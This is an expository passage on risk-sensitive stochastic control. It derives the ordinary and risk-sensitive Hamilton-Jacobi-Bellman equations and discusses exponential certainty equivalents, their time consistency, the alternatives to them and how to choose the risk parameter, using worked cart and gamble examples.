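# Risk-sensitive control in continuous time: exponential certainty equivalents and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

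## Controlled random systems and the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Stochastic control studies how to steer a partly random system so as to keep some cost low. In the standard version, the controller minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible random outcomes. Risk-sensitive control replaces that average with (1/θ) log E[exp(θ × cost)], which for positive θ also penalises variability in the cost. In continuous time, both versions lead to a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. Its solution gives the best control and the lowest achievable cost from every starting point. The risk-sensitive equation is the ordinary one with an extra term, so this section starts with the ordinary one.

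### State, control and cost

The noise in these problems is Brownian motion, a continuous random path W(t) that starts at zero. Over any interval of length h, it moves by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance h, independent of everything before. A typical move has size √h, which is much larger than h when h is small. The path is therefore too rough to have a velocity, and ordinary calculus needs a correction before it applies.

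Take a cart on a straight rail, with X(t) its distance from a target at 0. A motor supplies a velocity u(t), and vibration shakes the cart with intensity σ:

dX = u dt + σ dW.

Over a short time h, the cart moves by u·h plus σ times the Brownian increment. (A real cart has inertia. Treating velocity as the control keeps the state down to one number.) The general form is the controlled diffusion

dX = b(t,X,u) dt + σ(t,X,u) dW,

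where X may be a vector, b is the drift and σ may be a matrix. Sometimes σ depends on u because acting on the system makes it noisier; Andersson (2025), in *An introduction to stochastic control and filtering*, gives the example of imperfect motors whose own action disturbs the machine.

The equation does not always determine a path. In *Stochastic Control and Dynamic Asset Allocation*, dos Reis and Šiška (2025) rule this out with the usual assumption that b and σ grow at most linearly and are Lipschitz in the state, meaning that a change in x alters them by at most a fixed multiple of that change, whatever the control. Two noise-free exercises in their notes show what can go wrong without these conditions. The equation dX/dt = X² with X(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which tends to infinity as t approaches 1. The equation dX/dt = 2√|X| with X(0) = 0 has at least two solutions, X = 0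 and X = t².

An admissible control is a process u(t) that takes values in a permitted set, depends at each moment only on what has happened so far, and keeps the cost well defined. A feedback policy is a special case in which a rule π sets the control from the time and the current state, u(t) = π(t,X(t)). For the cart, the feedback policy π(t,x) = −2x drives back towards the target at twice the current distance. Under a feedback policy the state has the Markov property, meaning that once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a forecast of the future. This suggests that feedback policies may do as well as controls with a longer memory, though that needs a proof.

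The cost of a run has two parts:

C = ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(t,X(t),u(t)) dt + g(X(T)).

The running cost ℓ accumulates over time, and the terminal cost g is added at the end. For the cart, let ℓ = ½u², which penalizes effort, and g(x) = ½x², which penalizes missing the target. We must penalize or limit u in some way, or the controller could push arbitrarily hard without adding to the cost.

### Itô's formula and the generator

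Dynamic programming needs the rate at which a smooth function φ(t,X(t)) changes as X moves. Writing subscripts for partial derivatives, a Taylor expansion gives φ_t dt + φ_x dX + ½φ_xx (dX)² and smaller terms. Ordinary calculus drops the squared term. Here dX contains σ dW, whose square has average size σ² dt, the same order as dt, so the second-derivative term survives. For the cart the result is

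dφ = (φ_t + uφ_x + ½σ²φ_xx) dt + σφ_x dW.

This is Itô's formula. In several dimensions it reads dφ = (φ_t + Lᵘφ) dt + ∇φ·σ dW, with

Lᵘφ = b·∇φ + ½ tr(σσᵀD²φ),

where D²φ is the matrix of second derivatives and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The operator Lᵘ is the generator. Since the dW term averages to zero (given mild integrability conditions), Lᵘφ is the expected rate of change of φ(X) under control u. As a check, put φ = x² and switch the motor off. Then Lᵘφ = σ², so the mean squared distance of a free cart that starts at the target grows as σ²t, as it should for Brownian motion.

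### The value function and dynamic programming

The risk-neutral value function is the smallest expected cost still to come, from state x at time t:

V(t,x) = inf E[ ∫ₜᵀ ℓ(s,X(s),u(s)) ds + g(X(T)) | X(t) = x ],

with the infimum over admissible controls. It is an infimum and not a minimum because there may be no best control, although some control always comes within any given ε > 0 of the infimum.

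Bellman's dynamic programming principle relates V at one time to V at a later time s:

V(t,x) = inf E[ ∫ₜˢ ℓ(r,X(r),u(r)) dr + V(s,X(s)) | X(t) = x ].

A controller who plans only up to time s, and adds V(s,X(s)) to the cost accumulated by then, does as well as one who plans all the way to T. This holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and because the mean cost after s can be computed for each possible X(s) and then averaged. A different criterion might well lack this property.

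Pham (2014), in *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications*, remarks that the principle has a clear intuitive meaning but a technical proof. One half is easy because, whatever the controller does after s, the mean cost from there on cannot be less than V(s,X(s)). The idea for the other half is to follow a nearly optimal control up to s and then switch to a nearly optimal continuation from the point reached. This is harder because there are uncountably many such points, and the combined control must still be admissible. Dos Reis and Šiška divide the state space into countably many small pieces and assign one continuation to each. Because nearby starting points have nearby costs, the loss from sharing a continuation within a piece can be made arbitrarily small.

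### Deriving the equation

The HJB equation is what remains of the dynamic programming principle when the planning interval shrinks to nothing. The derivation below follows Andersson.

Hold the control at a constant v for a short time h and act optimally afterwards. The constant may be a poor choice, so

V(t,x) ≤ E[ V(t+h,X(t+h)) + ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ ℓ(r,X(r),v) dr ],

where X starts from x at time t. Subtract V(t,x) from both sides and divide by h. As h goes to zero the running-cost part tends to ℓ(t,x,v). Itô's formula, applied to V itself, turns the change in V into an integral of V_t + LᵛV plus a dW term with mean zero. In the limit

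0 ≤ V_t + LᵛV + ℓ(t,x,v) for every v.

Now suppose that an optimal feedback policy π exists. Running the same calculation with π in place of the constant gives equality at each step, so the right-hand side is exactly zero at v = π(t,x). An expression that never falls below zero, and reaches zero somewhere, has minimum zero:

V_t + inf_u{LᵘV + ℓ(t,x,u)} = 0, with V(T,x) = g(x).

The terminal condition holds because only the terminal cost remains at time T. The expression in braces is the current cost rate plus the expected rate at which the state's movement changes the future cost, and the optimal policy uses the u that minimises this sum. If V is known, the search over all random control processes therefore reduces to an ordinary minimisation over u at each point (t,x).

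The difficulty of the equation depends a good deal on σ. If the control does not affect the noise, the second derivatives of V enter linearly and standard methods for partial differential equations handle much of the analysis, but if the control does affect the noise, the equation is fully nonlinear.

The derivation also assumed that V has the derivatives that appear in the equation. Fleming and Soner (2006), in the standard monograph *Controlled Markov Processes and Viscosity Solutions*, note that the value function is typically not smooth enough to satisfy the equation in the classical sense, so the general theory uses a weaker notion, the viscosity solution. They add that explicit solutions exist in only a few cases.

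The cart is one of them. Its equation is

V_t + inf_u{uV_x + ½u²} + ½σ²V_xx = 0.

The minimum is at u = −V_x, which leaves V_t − ½V_x² + ½σ²V_xx = 0 with V(T,x) = ½x². Try V = ½p(t)x² + c(t). Matching the x² terms gives p′ = p² with p(T) = 1, hence p(t) = 1/(1 + T − t). The terms without x give c′ = −½σ²p with c(T) = 0. So

V(t,x) = x²/(2(1 + T − t)) + ½σ² log(1 + T − t), and π(t,x) = −x/(1 + T − t).

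The noise raises the expected cost through the second term of V, but σ does not appear in the policy. From a given position, the controller should push exactly as hard whether the rail shakes violently or not at all. Control theorists call this the certainty equivalence principle. The name is unfortunate here because, in the theory of risk, a certainty equivalent is the sure cost that a decision-maker ranks equal to a given random one.

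### What the expected cost leaves out

Set T = 1 and σ = 1, start the cart on the target, and consider policies of the form u = −kX. Itô's formula for ½X², with the running cost added in, gives the cost of a run as

C = ½ + (½k² − k) ∫₀¹ X² dt + ∫₀¹ X dW.

The last term has mean zero, and the middle term is zero at k = 0 and k = 2. Leaving the motor off therefore has the same expected cost, ½, as driving back at a speed of twice the current distance. With the motor off, all of that cost comes from missing the target, while at k = 2 much of it comes from effort.

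The costs of the two policies have quite different spreads. For both, the variance of the cost is the mean of ∫₀¹ X² dt, and the stiffer policy keeps X² small. The table also includes the optimal policy from above.

| Policy | Mean cost | Variance of cost | Chance of ending more than 2 from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor off, u = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.6% |
| Stiff, u = −2x | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.005% |
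| Optimal for expected cost, u = −x/(2 − t) | 0.347 | 0.193 | 0.5% |

Minimising expected cost gives no reason to prefer the second row to the first. That is right for someone who runs the cart thousands of times and cares about the total cost, since the fluctuations mostly cancel, but it is much less convincing for someone who runs it once with a wall at distance 2. The third row raises a different problem. The optimal policy has a clearly lower average cost than the stiff one, but its cost varies slightly more, and it leaves the cart far from the target nearly ninety times as often. Whether the lower average justifies this depends on how averse the controller is to a bad run, and the expected-cost problem has no parameter for that aversion.

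### Origins

Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, a survey of the long-run version of the problem, write that dissatisfaction of this kind was a major motive for risk-sensitive control. They trace the subject back to Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, the discrete-time counterpart of a controlled diffusion, the system moves from state to state with probabilities that depend on the chosen action. Howard and Matheson maximised the "certain equivalent" of the total reward for a decision-maker with constant risk sensitivity. They worked backwards from the end for processes of finite duration, and improved a stationary policy step by step for infinite ones.

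A year later, Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied the exponential criterion to linear systems with quadratic costs. The best controller is still linear but, unlike the cart's, depends on the noise. Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work to controllers that must estimate the state with a version of the Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for linear systems, and recovered a modified form of the certainty equivalence principle. Biswas and Borkar credit Whittle's work in the 1980s with giving the field a major push. In the 1981 paper, −θ measures risk aversion, so reversing the sign of θ converts its formulas to a convention in which positive θ means risk-averse.

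## The exponential certainty equivalent and why it suits dynamic programming

The standard way to make a controller averse to bad runs is to choose a disutility, a function D(c) that measures how bad a cost of c is, and minimise E[D(C)] instead of E[C]. If D is convex, each extra unit of cost adds more disutility than the one before, so the controller will accept a higher expected cost to reduce the spread of outcomes. Risk-sensitive control uses the exponential disutility D(c) = exp(θc) with θ > 0.

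### From disutility to a sure cost

An expected disutility is hard to interpret, since it is not in units of cost. Ghosh and Saha (2014), in *Risk-Sensitive Control of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, convert it back by asking what sure amount w the controller would pay in place of the random cost C. The two must have the same expected disutility, so exp(θw) = E[exp(θC)]. Solving for w gives the exponential certainty equivalent,

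CE_θ(C) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)].

For θ > 0, the certainty equivalent is an increasing function of E[exp(θC)], so the two criteria rank all policies identically. The exponential form is usually easier to calculate with, and the certainty equivalent is easier to interpret.

For θ < 0 the matching disutility is −exp(θc), which still rises with c but is concave, so the controller is risk-seeking. The formula for w stays the same, but dividing by a negative θ reverses the order, so minimising the certainty equivalent now means maximising E[exp(θC)].

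Because the exponential is convex, Jensen's inequality gives exp(θE[C]) ≤ E[exp(θC)]. For θ > 0, the certainty equivalent is therefore at least the expected cost, and the difference between them is the risk premium. As θ increases from −∞ to ∞, the certainty equivalent of a bounded cost increases from the cost's lowest possible value to its highest, passing through the mean at θ = 0.

### Variance and the higher cumulants

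The function log E[exp(θC)] is the cumulant generating function of C, and its Taylor coefficients are the cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high costs. Dividing the series by θ gives

CE_θ(C) = E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C) + (θ²/6) κ₃ + (θ³/24) κ₄ + …

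For small θ, the risk premium is thus about half of θ times the variance. If the cost is normally distributed, all cumulants after the second are zero, so the mean-variance formula is exact. In the cart example, leaving the motor off and driving back at twice the distance had the same expected cost. Driving back has the less variable cost, so its certainty equivalent is lower for any small positive θ.

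How small θ must be depends on the spread of the costs. Suppose a controller can either accept a certain cost of 10 or take a gamble that costs 5 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05. The gamble's cost has mean 7.75 and variance 143.7.

| θ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Mean + (θ/2) × variance | Exact choice | Choice by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.60 | 8.47 | Gamble | Gamble |
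| 0.03 | 11.36 | 9.91 | Pay 10 | Gamble |
| 0.05 | 15.99 | 11.34 | Pay 10 | Pay 10 |

At θ = 0.01 the controller takes the gamble, but at θ = 0.05 it would accept a certain cost of up to 15.99 to avoid it. The switch actually occurs at θ ≈ 0.0216, while the mean-variance approximation puts it at 0.0313, so the approximation leads to the wrong choice for any θ between the two. Most of the error comes from ignoring skewness. At θ = 0.05, including the third cumulant raises the approximation from 11.34 to 14.31, and including the fourth raises it to 15.92. The mean-variance approximation is only accurate when θ times the gap between the two outcomes is small, and here that product is 0.05 × 55 = 2.75.

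### The two properties that dynamic programming uses

Dynamic programming for expected cost relies on adding means and averaging in stages. The exponential certainty equivalent has a substitute for each.

Adding a known amount m to the cost adds m to the certainty equivalent:

CE_θ(C + m) = (1/θ) log( exp(θm) E[exp(θC)] ) = m + CE_θ(C).

This property is translation invariance. (Finance texts call it cash invariance.)

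Certainty equivalents also compose over time. Write CE_θ(C | s) for the certainty equivalent calculated with the information available at time s. Someone at an earlier time t can treat this as a random cost in its own right and take its certainty equivalent. The logarithm and the exponential cancel:

CE_θ( CE_θ(C | s) | t ) = (1/θ) log E[ E[exp(θC) | s] | t ] = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC) | t] = CE_θ(C | t).

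Now split the total cost into A, which accrues between t and s, and B, which comes later. At time s the amount A is known, so the two properties together give

CE_θ(A + B | t) = CE_θ( A + CE_θ(B | s) | t ).

A controller who arrives at time s can therefore minimise the certainty equivalent of B without knowing A, because in exponential form A multiplies every option by the same positive factor, exp(θA). The certainty equivalent also rises whenever its argument rises, so lowering the later value in every state lowers the value at t. The controller needs to remember only the current state of the system, as in the risk-neutral case.

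Translation invariance is rarer than the composition property. The composition argument works for the certainty equivalent D⁻¹(E[D(C)]) of any continuous, strictly increasing disutility, because D and its inverse cancel in the same way. Translation invariance fails, for example, when D(c) = c² for positive costs. The gamble in the table is then equivalent to a sure cost of 14.27, so the controller chooses the sure cost of 10. If the controller has already incurred a cost of 1,000, the sure option brings the total to 1,010 and the gamble is equivalent to a total of 1,007.82, so the controller chooses the gamble. Because the choice depends on the accumulated cost, a controller with squared disutility has to keep track of it.

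Adding a constant to the cost always adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent only if D is exponential or linear. For a small risk with mean zero and variance v around a cost of m, the certainty equivalent under D is about m + ½v D″(m)/D′(m). The second term must not change with m, so D″/D′ must equal some constant θ. Integrating gives D(c) = exp(θc), up to scale and an added constant, or a linear D if θ = 0. This sketch assumes that D is twice differentiable. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, cite Gerber, Nagumo and de Finetti for the full result, which only requires D to be continuous and strictly increasing on the whole real line.

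### Why not penalise the variance directly?

The criterion E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C) does not compose over time, although it is translation-invariant and looks more natural when the concern is variance.

Suppose a controller owes 20 if a fair coin comes up tails. On heads, it can pay either nothing or 2, and paying 2 brings no benefit. Let the controller minimize the mean cost plus θ/2 times the variance, with θ = 0.2. Before the toss, planning to pay nothing on heads gives a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, for a total of 20. Planning to pay 2 gives a mean of 11 and a variance of 81, for a total of 19.1. The best plan is therefore to pay 2 on heads, because this brings the good outcome closer to the bad one. Once heads has come up, no variance remains and the controller prefers to pay nothing. Under the exponential criterion, paying nothing is best both before and after the toss.

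This happens because variance is the sum of the average variance that remains after the toss and the variance of the conditional means. The second term depends on what would have happened on tails, which is irrelevant to a controller looking forward from heads. Dynamic programming on the original state space therefore cannot solve mean-variance problems in general (Smith and Chapman, 2021, *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*). The same is true of problems that use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst α fraction of outcomes.

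Even the exponential criterion loses the property if θ changes over time. *Dynamic risk measures* considers a risk parameter that may vary with time and with the information available: *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that the criterion is time-consistent when the parameter is constant. If instead the parameter rises, applying the certainty equivalents in stages gives at least as high a value as applying today's parameter to the whole cost, and usually a higher one. (Discounting raises a related difficulty, because it shrinks the effective θ as time passes.)

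### Theorems that single out the exponential

So far the argument has started from expected disutility. Kupper and Schachermayer start from a list of requirements that do not mention disutility at all. They consider a rule that assigns to every bounded random cost a value at each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, based on the information available then. Random costs are drawn from a model with fresh, continuously distributed randomness in every period. In the language of costs, their hypotheses are:

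- A zero cost has value zero, a higher cost never has a lower value, and adding an amount that is already known adds that amount to the value.
- The value at time 0 depends only on the probability distribution of the cost (law invariance).
- Replacing a cost by its value at a later time leaves the value at time 0 unchanged (time consistency).
- A cost that is positive with some positive probability, and otherwise zero, has a positive value (relevance).

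The only rules that meet all of these conditions are the exponential certainty equivalents with a single constant θ, together with the expected cost at θ = 0 and the worst case at θ = ∞. The best case, θ = −∞, does not qualify because it gives value zero to a cost that might not occur. The rules under which diversification never raises the value are exactly those with θ ≥ 0. The result also holds in continuous time, because a continuous-time rule gives a rule for any increasing sequence of dates.

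The proof starts with a coin toss that costs plus or minus ε and finds the sure adjustment that gives it value zero. Some exponential certainty equivalent also gives the adjusted toss value zero. By time consistency, the two rules also agree on a random walk made of many such tosses and stopped at any bounded random time. With a suitable stopping time, the walk can approximate the distribution of any bounded cost as closely as desired, so as ε shrinks the two rules must agree on all bounded costs.

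A companion theorem in the same paper drops translation invariance. Under strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions, the law-invariant and time-consistent functionals are then exactly the certainty equivalents D⁻¹(E[D(C)]). Adding translation invariance narrows these down to the exponential.

Law invariance is a stronger requirement than it appears, because two costs with the same distribution must have the same initial value even if one is revealed after the first period and the other only after the second. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two periods are enough for the uniqueness theorem, and then examine this assumption. If the value may also depend on when the uncertainty resolves, many more criteria are possible. Under a mild continuity condition, any relevant law-invariant rule, such as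 CVaR, can then be applied one period at a time, working backwards.

Such a recursive criterion differs from the CVaR of the total cost. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, observe that controlling risk at every step can be more cautious, which may be desirable or excessive depending on the application. With the exponential certainty equivalent and no discounting, the value computed step by step equals the value computed from the total cost.

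The theorem also depends on the assumption of time consistency. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, replace this assumption with the requirement that the value of a sum of independent costs equal the sum of their values. For bounded costs, the rules that satisfy this requirement and never assign a lower value to a higher cost are the weighted averages of exponential certainty equivalents with different θ. The plain average of the certainty equivalents at θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.05 is one such rule, but by Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem it cannot be time-consistent.

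Other criteria can still be optimised. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how Bäuerle and co-authors handle CVaR and other utilities by adding the accumulated reward to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that dynamic programming on whole distributions can optimise any expected utility over a finite undiscounted horizon. The difficulty is the amount of computation. Smith and Chapman modelled two stormwater tanks connected by a pump, using 3,976 grid points for the water levels. The exponential problem took 10 minutes to solve. The CVaR problem also needed a grid of 491 values for the accumulated cost and took 136 hours, though they had made little effort to optimise the code.

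### Heavy tails

The criterion is designed to weight large costs heavily, but this is also its most obvious weakness. If the probability of a cost above c falls more slowly than exponentially in c, E[exp(θC)] is infinite for every θ > 0. This happens with a lognormal cost, even though all its moments are finite. The criterion therefore cannot rank two policies with lognormal costs, however different they are, because both have an infinite certainty equivalent.

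When the cost is quadratic, the certainty equivalent can be infinite even if the noise is normal. With the motor off, the cart's cost is half the square of a standard normal variable, and its certainty equivalent is −log(1 − θ)/(2θ) for 0 < θ < 1 and infinite for θ ≥ 1. In some linear-quadratic problems, every policy has an infinite certainty equivalent once θ is large enough, which control theorists call breakdown.

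One reply is that real costs have an upper limit, as much of the theory assumes. Ghosh and Saha, for instance, take bounded running and terminal costs in their finite-horizon problem. This makes the certainty equivalent finite, but its value can depend heavily on the limit. If a cost of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million, then at θ = 0.05 the certainty equivalent is at least 1,000 − log(10⁶)/0.05, or about 724. Few engineers know the limit or such a probability well enough to rely on that number.

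Other criteria have their own drawbacks. Mu and colleagues recall a result of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz that, on the set of all random variables with finite moments, the expectation is the only rule that is both monotone and additive over independent costs. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) instead requires aversion to mean-preserving spreads, which widen a distribution without moving its mean. When costs have only a finite number of moments, at least two, the additive certainty equivalents that meet this requirement are the mean plus a non-negative multiple of the variance. The variance term can again lead the controller to throw away 2 on heads.

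### Wealth and large stakes

Because of translation invariance, past losses do not affect how a firm evaluates its next gamble, even if it has already lost almost everything. If the firm goes bankrupt at a fixed total loss, this seems wrong, and the modeller should include bankruptcy in the state or the terminal cost. Mu and colleagues point out that the same property makes exponential utility useful to an analyst who cannot observe people's wealth or the other risks they face, since neither affects the ranking of gambles as long as the other risks are independent. Among expected-utility criteria, only the exponential and the expectation have this invariance.

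A more serious objection concerns large stakes. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that, under expected utility, even slight aversion to modest risks implies absurd aversion to large ones. With exponential utility, someone who turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 must have θ of at least about 0.00091. They will also turn down an even chance of losing 765 or gaining any amount, because ½ exp(0.00091 × 765) is greater than 1, the disutility of declining the bet.

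Economists have offered two replies. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general theories of choice outside expected utility, so abandoning expected utility does not by itself remove the problem. Cox and Sadiraj, as summarised by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, argue that the problem affects utility defined over total wealth but not utility defined over income. The second reply is little help to the exponential, because the exponential ranks bets the same way at every level of wealth and the two-line calculation above used only the bets' gains and losses.

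It helps to treat θ as a design setting for one range of costs, not as a description of a person's attitude to all risks. The definition gives CE_θ(aC) = a CE_{aθ}(C) for any a > 0, so multiplying all costs by five has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying θ by five. At θ = 0.01, the controller in the table accepted the gamble between 5 and 60. If every cost is five times larger, the choice is between a gamble between 25 and 300 and a sure cost of 50. The gamble's certainty equivalent is then 79.9, so the same controller would refuse it. A value of θ chosen for one cart should therefore be checked again before it is used to design a fleet.

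### Choosing θ

One way to set θ is to ask the decision-maker about a reference gamble. Someone who is indifferent between a sure 10 and the gamble in the table has θ ≈ 0.0216. But this θ also determines the certainty equivalent of every other gamble, and the decision-maker may not agree with those values.

Smith and Chapman studied how easy the parameter is to interpret. (Their θ is −2 times the one here, and the values below are converted.) Their main test was a thermostat that tries to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C under skewed temperature disturbances. They computed the optimal policy for a range of θ and simulated ten million runs for each value and starting temperature. From starts of 19.8 and 20 °C, raising θ as far as 30 lowered the variance but raised the mean, as the small-θ expansion suggests. From 20.5 °C and above, this trade-off was negligible and held only over a narrow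 range of θ, beyond which a larger θ raised both the mean and the variance.

This can happen because the criterion also weighs the higher cumulants and may accept a worse mean and variance to reduce the extreme tail. An engineer therefore cannot assume that θ is a weight on variance. Rounding and overflow also limit how large θ can be, and in one version of the algorithm the calculation became unstable beyond θ = 4. The α in CVaR is easier to interpret because it is the fraction of outcomes counted as the worst cases. The exponential criterion's advantages are that it is fast to compute and that, in a linear-quadratic example from the same work, it gave a consistent trade-off between mean and variance over a wide range of θ.

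### A power of the cost instead

Lim and Zhou (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Control with HARA Utility*, object that exponential controllers prepare so thoroughly for the worst runs that they may do badly in normal ones. They propose a disutility from the HARA family (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion), which grows like a power of the cost. For D(c) = c^q with q > 1, the local risk aversion D″/D′ is (q − 1)/c, so it falls as the cost rises. This is why the controller in the earlier example with squared disutility (q = 2) refused a gamble at the start but accepted it after spending 1,000. It is at least debatable whether a controller should become bolder as losses accumulate.

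The method needs positive, bounded costs and an extra state variable for the accumulated cost. By Jensen's inequality, the HARA and exponential certainty equivalents are both upper bounds on the expected cost, so each guarantees a level of average performance. Lim and Zhou prove that the lowest HARA bound is no higher than the lowest exponential bound if the cost never falls below a certain level, a condition one can meet by adding a constant to the cost. They also solve a linear-quadratic problem in which the control affects the noise, for which the exponential criterion appeared to have no closed-form solution.

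However, a lower bound does not imply a lower cost. The power disutility is less risk-averse than the exponential in the region where the theorem applies, so its certainty equivalent must be closer to the mean. Supporting the original objection would require showing that the HARA controller has the lower expected cost when both controllers run on the same system. Lim and Zhou expected this to be true but could not prove it, and described it as an open problem.

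### Rewards and the sign of θ

Much of the literature, especially in reinforcement learning, maximises a reward R instead of minimising a cost. Setting C = −R turns one problem into the other, but the risk parameter has to change too. The sure reward equivalent to R is minus the certainty equivalent of the cost −R:

−CE_θ(−R) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)] = CE_{−θ}(R).

A risk-averse controller who minimises CE_θ of cost with positive θ therefore maximises the same formula for reward with −θ. Maximising (1/θ) log E[exp(θR)] with positive θ is risk-seeking. For example, at θ = 0.05, a gamble with reward 5 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05 scores 15.99, so the controller prefers it to a sure reward of 10, although its mean is only 7.75. At θ = −0.05 the same gamble scores 5.96, and the controller prefers the sure reward.

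Many authors put the minus sign into the definition, so that a positive parameter still means risk aversion. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] for a reward X and notes in a footnote that there is no consensus on the sign. When comparing formulas from different papers, it helps to check first which sign makes the certainty equivalent of a gamble worse than its mean.

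## Deriving the risk-sensitive Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

The risk-sensitive value function is the smallest certainty equivalent of the cost still to come:

V(t,x) = inf (1/θ) log E[ exp( θ∫ₜᵀ ℓ(s,X(s),u(s)) ds + θg(X(T)) ) | X(t) = x ],

with the infimum over admissible controls. The logarithm makes V awkward to work with directly. The exponential value function ψ = exp(θV) is an ordinary expectation, so the usual route is to derive an equation for ψ and then convert it into one for V. Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, take this route for systems in which the control affects only the drift. The same steps work when it also affects the noise. They assume that V is finite, and at some points that it is smooth, with a continuous first derivative in t and continuous second derivatives in x. Take θ to be positive for now.

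### Dynamic programming with products

Minimising the certainty equivalent is the same as minimising the expected exponential, so

ψ(t,x) = inf E[ exp( θ∫ₜᵀ ℓ ds + θg(X(T)) ) | X(t) = x ].

Split the remaining cost at some later time s. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the cost incurred before s becomes a factor in front of everything that comes after it. This gives the multiplicative dynamic programming principle:

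ψ(t,x) = inf E[ exp(θ∫ₜˢ ℓ dr) ψ(s,X(s)) | X(t) = x ].

It is the composition property of certainty equivalents in exponential form.

Davis and Lleo (2011), in *Jump-Diffusion Risk-Sensitive Asset Management II*, compare the exponential criterion to the value of a payment of 1 at time T, discounted at a rate that the controller influences. With costs instead of rewards, the discount rate is −θℓ, so it may be easier to think of a debt with interest rate θℓ. The controller wants to minimize the expected final debt, which grows faster during periods of high running cost.

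This principle does not require V to be smooth. In *Relationship between MP and DPP for Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Dong and Shi (2026) take it from a theorem by Moon. They assume that the set of permitted controls is compact, that b and σ are Lipschitz in the state, and that ℓ and g are bounded and Lipschitz.

### The equation for ψ

As in the risk-neutral derivation, hold the control at a constant v from t to t + h and act optimally afterwards. Then

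ψ(t,x) ≤ E[ A(t+h) ψ(t+h,X(t+h)) ], where A(s) = exp(θ∫ₜˢ ℓ(r,X(r),v) dr).

The factor A starts at 1 and satisfies dA = θℓA ds. It has no dW term, so the ordinary product rule applies to Aψ. Together with Itô's formula for ψ, it gives

d(Aψ) = A(ψ_t + Lᵛψ + θℓψ) ds + A∇ψ·σ dW.

This step is only formal, because Itô's formula uses derivatives of ψ that we have not shown to exist. The next step also requires the dW term to have mean zero, which is a stronger requirement than in the risk-neutral problem because A and ∇ψ both involve exponentials of the cost.

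Take expectations and let h go to zero as before. Since A tends to 1,

0 ≤ ψ_t + Lᵛψ + θℓ(t,x,v)ψ for every v.

An optimal feedback policy, if there is one, gives equality. Therefore

ψ_t + inf_u{Lᵘψ + θℓ(t,x,u)ψ} = 0, with ψ(T,x) = exp(θg(x)).

For a fixed policy, the infimum disappears and the equation is linear in ψ. Its solution is the expected exponential cost of that policy, by the Feynman-Kac formula.

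### Taking the logarithm

To obtain the equation for V, substitute ψ = exp(θV). The derivatives are

ψ_t = θψV_t,

∇ψ = θψ∇V,

D²ψ = θψ(D²V + θ∇V∇Vᵀ).

The last line has two terms because θψ∇V is a product, and both ψ and ∇V vary with x. Multiplying by ½σσᵀ and taking the trace turns ∇V∇Vᵀ into ½|σᵀ∇V|², so

Lᵘψ = θψ( LᵘV + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|² ).

Every term of the ψ equation now contains the factor θψ. This factor is positive and does not depend on u, so it can move outside the infimum:

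θψ( V_t + inf_u{LᵘV + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|²} ) = 0.

Dividing by θψ leaves the risk-sensitive HJB equation,

V_t + inf_u{LᵘV + ℓ(t,x,u) + (θ/2)|σ(t,x,u)ᵀ∇V|²} = 0, with V(T,x) = g(x).

This equation differs from the ordinary HJB equation only in the last term, which vanishes as θ tends to zero. The survey *Controlled diffusion processes* credits Fleming and his collaborators with introducing this logarithmic transformation into control. The transformation descends from the Cole-Hopf transformation, which links Burgers' equation in fluid dynamics to the heat equation.

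The cart with its motor off gives a quick check. Its ψ equation is ψ_t + ½σ²ψ_xx = 0 with ψ(T,x) = exp(½θx²). Writing D = 1 − θσ²(T − t), and assuming that D is positive, the solution gives

V(t,x) = x²/(2D) − log(D)/(2θ).

The three terms of the V equation are then

V_t = −θσ²x²/(2D²) − σ²/(2D), ½σ²V_xx = σ²/(2D), and (θ/2)σ²V_x² = θσ²x²/(2D²),

which add up to zero. For a cart that starts on the target with σ = T = 1, the formula gives −log(1 − θ)/(2θ), the value found earlier directly from the distribution of the cost.

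Since ψ is positive, it is smooth exactly when V is, so taking the logarithm requires no further smoothness assumption. But V is not always smooth. In one of Dong and Shi's examples, V has slope 1 just to the left of x = 0 and slope 1 − k(T − t) just to the right, where k is a positive constant. V_x and V_xx therefore do not exist at x = 0, and the derivation above does not apply.

### Risk-seeking controllers

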